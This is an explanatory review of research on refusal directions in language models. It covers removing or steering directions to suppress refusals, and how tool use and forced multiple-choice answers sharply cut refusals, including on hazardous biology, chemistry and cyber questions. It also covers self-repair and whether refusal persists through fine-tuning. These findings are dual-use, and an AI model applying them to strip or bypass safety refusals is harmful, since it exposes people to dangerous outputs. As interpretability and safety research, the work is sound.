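Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared control knob. This fits the results at the highest dose, where the model refuses almost everything, but any effective refusal direction would produce the same results at that dose. At three times the weakest dose, one direction causes more than twice as many mistaken refusals as another. They acknowledge in the appendix that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate doses.

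The directions also change the reasons the model gives for refusing, which a yes-or-no count of refusals would miss. When the team steered Gemma with the direction from prompts that treat it as a person, every refusal of a harmful request cited the model's own limitations, whereas with the direction from professional-advice prompts, every refusal cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was still the most common reason after steering with the first direction.

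Removal gave more varied results. The team removed a direction derived from safety prompts and tested Gemma on requests it had previously refused. Gemma still refused at most 15% of the requests in each content-policy set and 4% of those from XSTest, but 34% to 45% of the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and personal ones. The other two models showed a similar pattern, but their figures don't measure a change because the team tested them on the requests that Gemma had refused, rather than on ones they had refused themselves.

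In another experiment, the team removed each of the 11 directions in turn and tested the model on refused prompts of every kind. In Gemma, removing any one direction stopped at most 14% of the refusals. Removing the hate-speech direction stopped only 1 of 163 refusals in the group that includes hate speech, so the low rates are not just a result of each direction carrying only its own kind of refusal. Removing the direction from the WildGuardMix safety set stopped 2% of refusals, but removing one from a different selection of 32 harmful prompts in that set stopped 76%. This suggests that the choice of examples can matter as much as the kind of refusal.

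Directions built from a mixture of all 11 kinds did much better in two models. In Gemma, the best of five samples stopped 81% of refusals and the average was 79%. In Llama, the best stopped 70% and the average was 66%. The paper also reports 87% for a mixed direction in Qwen-7B, but its appendix gives that figure for the selection from WildGuardMix alone. The mixed directions in Qwen averaged only 27% to 51%, depending on how the team drew the mixture. The evidence that one mixed direction is broadly effective is therefore good for Gemma and Llama and weaker for Qwen.

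Gemma's 81% is also a real example of an average that obscures poor results in some categories. Removal stopped 158 of 163 refusals of content-policy and XSTest requests (97%), but only 26 of 64 refusals of the other four kinds (41%). The direction therefore accounts for nearly all refusals in one broad class, but far from all refusals in general. These results don't show how many dimensions each kind of refusal needs.

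### Two kinds of refusal at three layers

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used two kinds of refusal as controls for each other. Gemma-2-9B refuses harmful requests and questions about itself, such as a request to reveal its system prompt. For each kind of refusal, they removed the 250 most closely associated features at layer 20, rather than a single direction. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

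| Features removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about itself | Refusals of factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Associated with harm | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Associated with self-reference | 95% | 35% | 0% |

General damage is unlikely to explain this pattern, because each removal left the other kind of refusal almost unchanged. But the evaluation used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, so the percentages are rough.

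The drop from 100% to 35% also overstates the change. A language model judge with finer categories classified 65% of Gemma's original responses about itself as refusals and 35% as deflections, which change the subject without openly declining. After removal, the split was 40% refusals, 50% deflections and 10% neither. Gemma mostly stopped using the formal wording of a refusal but still didn't answer. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, the average rose by only 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.55.

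The results also depended on the layer. Removing the harm features at layer 9 hardly changed compliance with harmful requests (+0.05), but removing them at layers 20 and 31 raised it by 0.85 and 0.75. The side effect on questions about the model itself was 0.05 at layer 20 and 0.65 at layer 31. The features would therefore seem specific to harm if an experimenter tested only layer 20, but not if they tested only layer 31.

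Khindkar and Povarova explain the late side effect by noting that many of the top harm features at layer 31 represent apologies and warnings. This is plausible, as any refusal may need such wording. They also infer two separate circuits from the different layer profiles. The evidence for this is weaker, because they tested only three of the model's 42 layers and the self-reference features had a small effect at each (+0.35, +0.20 and +0.20).

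They then added a harm direction, computed as a difference in means, to the questions about the model itself. Adding it at its natural size raised the frequency of words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 7.11 per 100 tokens, and doubling the size raised it to 10.37. Random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the questions but gave different reasons, so counting only refusals would have shown little effect.

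Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised the frequency of phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75. The harm direction's absolute increase was about three times as large and its proportional increase was smaller, although Khindkar and Povarova call its effect about ten times larger. The two word lists also differ in length, so these rates can't show which direction influences wording more.

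### Tools and multiple-choice questions

Many current systems can act through software tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) presented the same harmful tasks to eight models in several ways. All eight refused less often when instructed to act through a tool. The drop was largest in Llama-3.1-8B and smallest in Gemma-4-12B.

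| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B refuses | Gemma-4-12B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| System prompt for an agent, no tools | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| Tools available, instruction to answer in prose | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Instruction to use the tools | 9.6% | 78.0% |

The agent prompt alone made little difference, but simply having tools available accounted for a substantial part of the drop. The team identified tool use by checking for the relevant calls but used a language model to judge the conversations, so some of the gap may come from the difference in scoring.

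The models still distinguished harmful from harmless tool tasks, and a harm direction computed from conversations separated them with a detection score of 0.76 to 0.91. But that direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71 with the harm direction computed from tool tasks, while directions computed from two samples of the same setting had a similarity of at least 0.94. A direction computed from chat prompts may therefore miss much of the signal in a tool-using system.

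When activations had the same component along the harm direction, the models refused tool tasks less often than conversational requests. The difference was 43 to 98 percentage points among the third of tasks with the lowest components. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tool use changes how a model turns recognition of harm into refusal. Their comparison assumes that equal components mean the model recognizes harm equally strongly in both settings. That is uncertain, because switching to tools moves activations along the harm direction no more than along random directions, and part of the shift could be an incidental effect of the format.

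Asking a question in multiple-choice form can suppress refusal almost completely. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues tested two models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without answer options. Without options, Llama-3.1-8B refused some of the questions in at least six of ten runs. With options, it almost never refused those same questions, and it answered them about as accurately as the other multiple-choice questions.

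The cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter. On questions the model usually refused, this instruction lowered the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that it faced a multiple-choice question left the probability at 0.34 to 0.52. Consistent with this, the cosine between the layer 11 activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 for the open questions and 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The evidence from Qwen3-8B was much weaker, because the model refused few questions and its cosines were near zero in both formats.

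Such questions can't show whether removal stops refusals, because the model doesn't refuse them even before removal. If an experimenter mixes them into that half of the set and reports only the results after removal, removal will appear to have stopped refusals that the format had already prevented. The questions are useful in the other half. Removing the refusal direction from Llama left its choice of letters essentially unchanged, which suggests that the direction doesn't carry the knowledge needed to answer.

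### Why damage weakens a causal claim

An intervention that badly damages a model can reduce refusals along with most of the model's other behaviors. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, and an intervention turns 40 of the 100 responses into gibberish at random. About 57 refusals remain, a drop of 40%, even though the intervention doesn't affect refusal specifically. Among the 60 coherent responses, the refusal rate is still about 95%.

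Dropping gibberish responses from the count solves the problem only if the intervention produces them at random. It might mainly affect responses that would have been refusals. With 57 coherent refusals, 3 coherent answers and 40 gibberish responses, the refusal rate could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, depending on what the gibberish responses would have been.

An altered model may stop refusing because it no longer understands a request well enough to recognize that it is dangerous, even if its replies are still fluent. The experimenter can check for this by asking the model to summarize the request and classify it as harmful or harmless. If it can still do both but no longer refuses, a loss of understanding is a less likely explanation.

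A direction may play a part in refusal even if removing it damages other abilities, since the model may use one direction for several purposes. The drop in TruthfulQA scores after removal in 2024 is a possible example. But when there is damage, the model could also be refusing less because it is generally impaired, and each of the usual measures misses some kinds of damage.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
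|---|---|---|
| Short-answer benchmark | Loss of knowledge | Breakdown in longer text |
| Long reasoning benchmark | Loss of sustained problem-solving | Small losses, if it has few questions |
| Divergence on unrelated prompts | Small shifts in word probabilities | Whether the answers got worse |
| Coherence score | Repetition and gibberish | Fluent errors and evasions |
| Tests of neighboring behaviors | Changes in caution, deflection or honesty | Any behavior nobody thought to test |

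Short-answer benchmarks are popular because they are quick to run and easy to score, but they can miss damage that appears in longer answers. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models on 1,000 MMLU questions, limiting each answer to four tokens. Removing a refusal direction changed accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, and removing a random one changed it by at most 0.6. The random control is useful, but four tokens leave little room for a breakdown to show. Dang and Ngo found no loss on tests with tightly constrained answers under any of their removal methods, including the one that made half of Gemma-2-9B's free-text answers collapse into repetition.

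A benchmark score from very short answers can't rule out damage that shows up in longer outputs. Suppose removing the direction gives each generated token a 1 in 50,000 chance of permanently derailing the text. A four-token answer would then fail 0.008% of the time, while a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would fail with probability 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 18%. These figures are only illustrative, since real models sometimes recover from errors.

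Divergence measures compare the probabilities that the original and modified models give to each possible next word. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

where p is the original model's probability for the word w and q is the modified model's. If the original gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the modified model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) computed it over 50 tokens on each of 100 harmless prompts, using teacher forcing, which means that both models read the same fixed text at every step.

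Teacher forcing makes the comparison fair but hides errors that build up, because the modified model never has to continue from its own mistakes. The average can also hide a large change at one crucial word. Removal substantially rewrote many of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmless requests, but Dang and Ngo found that most of these rewrites did not make the answers worse. Across 56 modified models, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that changes in ability were related to teacher-forced divergence but not to the divergence score used to select the models.

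Neighboring behaviors are especially important to check when the disposition has unclear boundaries. For refusal, they include warnings, requests for clarification, corrections of a false premise and admissions of ignorance. Joad and colleagues compared two automatic ways of counting refusals with the labels on which human annotators agreed. Phrase matching gave the same label for 90.0% of responses, and a trained classifier called WildGuard did so for 96.3%. The annotators disagreed with each other about roughly 11% of all responses, including requests for clarification and partial answers. An intervention that turns refusals into responses like these could look like a success or a failure depending on the classifier.

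### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a refusal can originate at many points. Small errors can also build up over their long outputs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four of these models. Two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-8B had learned to reason by imitating larger models, while GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety policies.

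To test whether the written reasoning affects refusal, the team generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. They scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the reasoning influences the decision, answers from the same chain should vary less than all the answers to that prompt. When they fixed the chain, the average standard deviation fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in DeepSeek-Llama-8B and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B.

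Part of that fall would happen even if the reasoning had no influence. If 1 of 25 answers complies and the rest refuse, the overall standard deviation is 0.196. When the answers are divided into five groups of five, the group with the compliant answer has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the other four have 0, for an average of 0.08. Shuffling the answers among the chains would show how much of the fall to expect by chance.

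Individual prompts provide stronger evidence. For one harmful request, the team took five chains of thought from DeepSeek-Llama-8B and generated ten answers from each. The model refused in all ten answers after three of the chains and complied in all ten after the other two. On prompts like this one, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, and two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome usually developed more gradually.

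The team then computed two refusal directions for each model, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning begins, and one from all the reasoning tokens. They removed each direction at every layer and tested the models on 24 requests that all four had always refused. The table gives the average compliance score, with unfinished responses counted as 0.

| Model | Prompt direction removed | Reasoning direction removed |
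|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Both directions clearly affected refusal in every model, but neither was consistently better. The scores may be slightly too high because the team chose the layer for each direction using part of the test set.

The results for DeepSeek-Llama-8B again show how much the choice of prompts matters. Removing the prompt direction cut the model's refusals from 38.7% to 10.1% on the full test set of 487 requests, but it was much less effective on the requests that the model had always refused, with a score of 0.29.

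GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.56 for a different reason. After the prompt direction was removed, the model failed to finish 39.9% of its responses, up from 2.4%, and some fell into endless loops or gibberish. Each unfinished response counts as 0, so the finished ones must have averaged about 0.94. The overall score doesn't show that the model complied almost fully when it didn't break down.

To measure wider damage, Yamaguchi and colleagues used AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. Losses this consistent are unlikely to be noise, but the individual results are imprecise. AIME 2025, for example, has only 30 problems, so a model that solved 20 before removal and 17 afterward would have lost 15% of its score.

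They conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. The losses fit that conclusion, but the study doesn't include benchmark scores after removing a random direction. Without them, we can't tell whether the losses come from removing the refusal direction in particular or whether long reasoning is sensitive to any change at every layer. Qwen3-8B was also among the six models in the MMLU test, where its accuracy was 69.4% before a refusal direction was removed and 70.1% after, so a benchmark of four-token answers would not have revealed the losses in longer reasoning.

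The prompt and reasoning directions generally had low cosine similarity, which the team takes as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal. The way they computed the reasoning direction may also have lowered the similarity. Chains that end in compliance contain a lot of work on the task, while those that end in refusal contain more discussion of why the model should decline, so the difference in means could point partly toward problem-solving in general. Removing it would then lower scores in mathematics and science. The team ran the benchmarks only after removing the reasoning direction. Running them after removing the prompt direction, and after removing equally prominent directions unrelated to refusal, would test this explanation.

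## Account for the behavior that remains

Suppose a model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, and still refuses 20 of them after an experimenter removes the direction r. The model may have a second way to produce refusals, but flaws in the experiment could also explain those 20.

| Explanation | Follow-up measurement | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer counts other responses as refusals | Read the 20 responses | Many are not refusals |
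| r is a poor estimate of the right direction | Compute a new direction from more prompts or by another method, and remove it instead of r | Fewer refusals remain |
| The removal covers too few layers or tokens | Record the component along r throughout the altered run | The component reappears at a later layer or token |
| Some prompts use a different mechanism | Sort the 20 prompts by topic and format, and run them again | The model keeps refusing the same kinds of prompt |
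| A second route is always active | Remove the candidate route while r is in place | Refusal weakens |
| A backup acts only after removal | Remove the candidate route with r in place, and again with r removed | The candidate matters only once r is gone |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the first four are the easiest to check. To test whether r is a poor estimate, the experimenter should remove the new direction instead of r. Removing both wouldn't distinguish a poor estimate from a second route, because it would reduce refusals in either case.

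If the removal covers every layer and token, the component along r cannot return, so the remaining refusals must depend on other directions. Sorting these refusals by kind of request can also be informative. When Joad and colleagues removed a mixed refusal direction from Gemma, 38 of the 43 remaining refusals came from four kinds of request.

### What the scorer adds

Let p be the true refusal rate after removal, s the share of real refusals that the scorer detects, and f its false-positive rate, the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as refusals. Then

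measured rate = s p + f(1 − p)

If removing the direction eliminates every refusal, a scorer with a false-positive rate of 8% will still label about 8% of responses as refusals. This error has little effect before removal, when nearly every response is a refusal and few responses are left to mislabel as one.

Solving for p gives a correction:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

With a measured rate of 20%, s = 96% and f = 8%, the true rate is 0.12/0.88, or about 14%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the estimate of f. If the experimenter checks 50 responses that are not refusals and finds that the scorer mislabeled 4, the 95% Wilson interval for f runs from 3% to 19%. The corrected refusal rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 18%, before allowing for sampling error in the measured 20%.

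The responses used to estimate f should come from the altered model, because its answers to harmful requests may contain warnings and apologies that ordinary answers lack, and these are likely to cause scoring errors. A general agreement rate, such as the 90.0% that Joad and colleagues reported for phrase matching, can't replace this estimate because it combines false positives with missed refusals. With only 20 flagged responses, it is easier to read them all and check a sample of the other 80 for missed refusals.

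### The Hydra effect and self-repair

If the surviving refusals are real, later parts of the model may be compensating for the removal, which is known as self-repair. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output, and when the researchers removed those heads, others did more of the copying.

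McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top choice for the next word, with all later layers held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that score when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets the later layers respond. (Pearl's direct and total effects, by contrast, were effects of the prompt.)

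The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also lose information they might need. Instead, the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. McGrath and colleagues give two simple ways this can happen. Let the output be

y = x + f(x, u)

where x is a component that normally equals the input u.

| Mechanism | f | Output normally | Output with x set to 0 |
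|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −x | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 while x = u, otherwise u | u | u |

In both erasure and self-repair, x has a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero. With erasure, a later part always cancels x, so x never affects the output. With self-repair, a later part produces the same effect as x, but only when x is missing.

After researchers removed an attention layer from the Chinchilla model, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the top word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of only about 0.3. This self-repair can't come from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it. Wang and colleagues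 had suspected that dropout causes self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads, several families of models, and ordinary text from the models' pretraining data. They measured

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Removing a head sometimes raised the right word's score. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

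Part of the effect doesn't involve any later head or neuron. Before a model scores the next word, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, which lowers the factor to S′ and magnifies everything that remains:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in length can therefore produce almost all the self-repair in the previous example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Removing a refusal direction could similarly magnify any other signal for refusal. An experimenter can check for this by holding S at its original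 value during the removal.

They also found neurons that partly cancel an earlier head. If the head adds 1.0 to a word's score and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the model appears to have repaired the other 0.7.

### Counterweights and the dose law

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this kind of cancellation is the general explanation of self-repair. In their account, some later parts of the model counteract the main signal all the time and do so less as it weakens, and no part takes over after a removal.

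They tested the idea on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models that judged whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the team set them to a series of values:

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

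Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of λ = 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Then m is 3, Δ is −2, and a(λ) = 3 + λ on the true statement. The false statement's value corresponds to λ = −1, but setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −3, so an experimenter who meant only to delete the signal would strongly reverse it. Replacing the neuron's value with its mean over many prompts avoids this on average but can still give an extreme λ on pairs where Δ is small.

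At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later direction contributed to the right verdict. They gave that direction the value it had on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose, and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. The contribution approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is a direction's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is the strength of its connection to the core. A direction with negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core signal weakens, and one with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. For one neuron in Llama-3-8B, own was −0.015 and γ was −0.032, so its contribution was −0.047 at the normal dose, −0.015 at the midpoint and 0.017 at full reversal. The neuron went from opposing the right verdict to supporting it without switching between two modes.

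A single removal can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, as these invented contributions show.

| Dose λ | Counterweight | Backup with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Both contributions rise by 0.6 between the normal dose and the midpoint. Only the measurement at 0.5 shows that one rises steadily and the other suddenly.

By the team's criterion, 68 of the 81 later directions followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The team fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5, where the typical error was 9% of the direction's range. At full reversal in Gemma, a single neuron restored 17% of the lost preference on true statements and 25% on false ones.

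To count among the 68, a direction only needed a slope reliably different from zero. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, so the good predictions show a smooth response but don't rule out smooth curves other than a line. The lines usually failed to predict the response beyond full reversal. The 52 to 16 split may not be typical, because the team chose directions that the model's parameters link to words such as "true" and "lie".

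Ahmad and colleagues suggest that refusals that return after removal may also come from counterweights, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that their account would be contradicted by a part that has no connection to the core in the normal model and becomes active only after removal.

### Remove the main circuit, then search again

Ordinary searches for important components can miss a backup entirely. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove this with an example that amounts to

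output = q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the main circuit works and 0 after its removal, and b is 1 while the backup is present and 0 after its removal. With q = 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. Removing the backup from the intact model therefore has no effect, and neither does removing a component that does nothing. Their gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change, are both zero as well. With q = 0 the output equals b, and the backup carries the whole behavior.

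Their method therefore measures each candidate u twice, once with the main circuit S present and once with it removed:

score(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u alone

The effect is the size of the change in the model's next-word probabilities, which for small changes is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Subtracting the second term prevents a component from ranking highly just because it was already important.

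The team tested the method on Wang and colleagues' task, using the three main heads that copy the right name and eight known backups. The method scored 0.94 at detecting the backups, compared with 0.60 for removing each head from the intact model. The score fell to an average of 0.40, below chance, when the team instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. Even when the team removed the three main heads, only four of the top eight candidates were known backups.

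Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters by removing the main heads and freezing the backups at their pre-removal outputs. Removing the main heads alone lowered the preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the eight known backups lowered it by a further 0.57, so their response had been preventing a much larger drop. Freezing the method's own top eight heads instead lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

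The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across 12 further tests covering four kinds of circuit, the average correlation between the method's scores and the repair each head carried was only 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of them. The method also needs the main circuit as a starting point. For refusal, an experimenter could use r, but any error in r would affect the search.

### Three removals

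Once there is a candidate B, three measurements give a first indication of how it relates to the original direction A. Let D(A), D(B) and D(AB) be the drops in behavior after removing A, B and both. The interaction is

I = D(AB) − D(A) − D(B)

In this invented example, the behavior is a graded preference for refusing that starts at 10.

| Relationship | D(A) | D(B) | D(AB) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
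| Independent routes | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| B is a backup for A | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| A and B back each other up | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| A and B lie on one shared route | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| B is a counterweight to A | 2 | −4 | 2 | 4 |

The effects of removing A and B add up if the two belong to independent routes. If they lie on the same route, removing either one blocks it, so removing the other as well changes nothing. A positive interaction does not prove that B is a backup, because a counterweight also produces a positive interaction. B is a counterweight if removing it alone strengthens the behavior and removing it after A has no further effect.

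In GPT-2 Small, removing the three main heads lowered the preference for the right name by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30. The interaction of 0.72 (1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30) fits two groups that back each other up. Even so, 1.27 of the original 2.57 remained after the joint removal, so these eleven heads leave about half of the preference unexplained.

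The choice of scale can create a false interaction. In the earlier threshold model with two signals of 1.2, for example, counting refusals makes the signals look like backups for each other, even though their effects on the underlying total are additive. The experimenter should therefore use a graded measure where possible, such as the log-odds of refusing, and run all the conditions on the same prompts in order to compute the interaction for each prompt and then average.

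### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

Ahmad and colleagues describe self-repair as the release of a constant opposition, while Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active. The measurements are closer than these descriptions suggest. When Gong and colleagues weakened the main heads in four equal steps, the average effect of removing a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of an abrupt switch. The backups weren't fully dormant, since together they contributed 0.57 to the right name's lead before the main heads were removed and 1.68 afterward.

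Even the perfectly dormant backup in the proof fits the dose law. If q can vary between 0 and 1, the backup contributes 1 − q, which is a straight line with own = 1 and γ = −1. It contributes nothing in the normal model, yet its connection to the main circuit never changes. Only a backup that stayed at zero until the main signal fell below some level would clearly conflict with the law.

The 133 heads in GPT-2 Small other than the main heads and the known backups also behaved like counterweights. Together they lowered the right name's lead by 0.77 before the removal and raised it by 0.39 afterward. That change of about 1.2 is slightly larger than the backups' increase of 1.1. Conditional co-ablation is likely to miss much of this kind of compensation because it selects components whose effect grows, while a counterweight's effect shrinks as it opposes the right name less.

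The two studies disagree about one head, the sixth in layer 10. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response in the same head (γ = −0.012, standard error 0.007). The disagreement may come from the methods. Gong and colleagues set three main heads to zero, whereas Ahmad and colleagues gave two of them values from a partner prompt. The studies also measured the head's contribution differently, and under another version of Ahmad and colleagues' measure, the head did follow the law.

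Neither study tested refusal, but an experimenter can combine their methods to investigate the 20 refusals in the opening example, by removing r while freezing a candidate at the outputs it had before the removal. If the refusals continue, they don't depend on the candidate's response to the removal, although the candidate could still be a second route that is always active. If the refusals stop, the candidate's response was sustaining them. The experimenter can then set the component along r to several values between its averages on harmful and harmless prompts to see whether that response is gradual or sudden.

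Freezing is harder with free-form answers than with a single next word. The altered model soon writes different text, so outputs saved from the original run no longer match its tokens. The experimenter can freeze the candidate over the prompt, which is the same in both runs, and then score the start of the answer. This tests only how a refusal begins, and Kazei's steering results showed that a response can open like a refusal and still answer the question.

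## Repeat the test through further training

Self-repair happens within a single run, while the model's weights stay fixed. Further training changes the weights, so a direction that mediated a disposition when it was tested may not mediate it afterward. Developers and customers often train released models on new tasks, many of them unrelated to the disposition. A test on a fixed model leaves four questions unanswered, and each needs its own experiment.

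| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Does a direction found earlier still carry the disposition? | Train the model further, then remove the old direction |
| Does a removal built into the weights last? | Edit the weights, train the model, then measure the behavior |
| Can the disposition form while the direction is held out? | Remove the direction throughout training, then test the model without the removal |
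| Does the disposition return by another route? | If the behavior comes back, check whether it depends on the old direction or a new one |

### Track the direction across checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some stage of its training. At checkpoint k, the experimenter computes a new difference in means dₖ from the same prompts, layer and token position as before, scales it to the unit vector rₖ, and records three numbers:

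length = |dₖ|

rotation = r₀·rₖ, the cosine with the original direction

effect of removal = 1 − (refusal rate with rₖ removed) / (refusal rate without removal)

The length measures how far apart the average activations for harmful and harmless requests are, and the cosine measures how closely the difference still points the same way. Testing whether refusal depends on the direction requires removing it and measuring the effect.

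Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, took all three measurements while training Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on three ordinary tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. Such training often erodes refusal even though the data are harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared training on the tasks alone with two safeguards that mix 500 stored examples into each task's data. In supervised replay, the model trains on supplied refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. In distillation, it learns to reproduce the original model's word scores on the same examples.

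The table gives results after the last task, averaged over three task orders. The harmful answers are responses to HarmBench requests, and the last two columns come from a separate set of 60 harmful requests.

| Model and training | Harmful answers | Length | Cosine with original | Refusals | Share that removal stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 2.77 | 1 | 97% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 38.3% | 2.43 | 0.89 | 64% | 65% |
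| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2% | 2.51 | 0.83 | 100% | 6% |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 2.79 | 0.995 | 98% | 71% |
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 2.89 | 1 | 72% | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 69.6% | 2.08 | 0.74 | 15% | −29% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0% | 2.44 | 0.72 | 99% | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 2.92 | 0.98 | 70% | 32% |

The amount of rotation is a poor guide to how the model behaves. In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with supervised replay rotated the direction by about the same amount, but the first model answered most harmful requests and the second almost none. Rotation is also a poor guide to whether removing the direction still works. In Llama, the cosine was 0.89 after the tasks alone and 0.83 after supervised replay, but removing the direction stopped 65% of refusals in the first case and 6% in the second. With replay, the figure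 had already fallen to 3% after the first task, and it ended at about 6% in each of three training runs on one task order.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that the 6% doesn't prove that refusal has become multidimensional, because they computed the direction at only one layer and another direction or layer might account for the refusals. A simpler possibility is that the model may be so far past its threshold for refusing that it keeps refusing after losing much of the signal, like the toy model with two signals of 1.2. Consistent with this, Llama refused 25% of the harmless prompts in XSTest after supervised replay, up from 5%. Measuring the probability of a refusal, instead of counting refusals, would help show whether the signal had weakened.

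The −29% for Mistral shows a weakness of the formula. A refusal rate of 15% is 9 prompts in 60, so the negative value corresponds to about three extra refusals. When the team repeated the training with different random seeds, the percentage had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. The raw counts should appear next to any such ratio.

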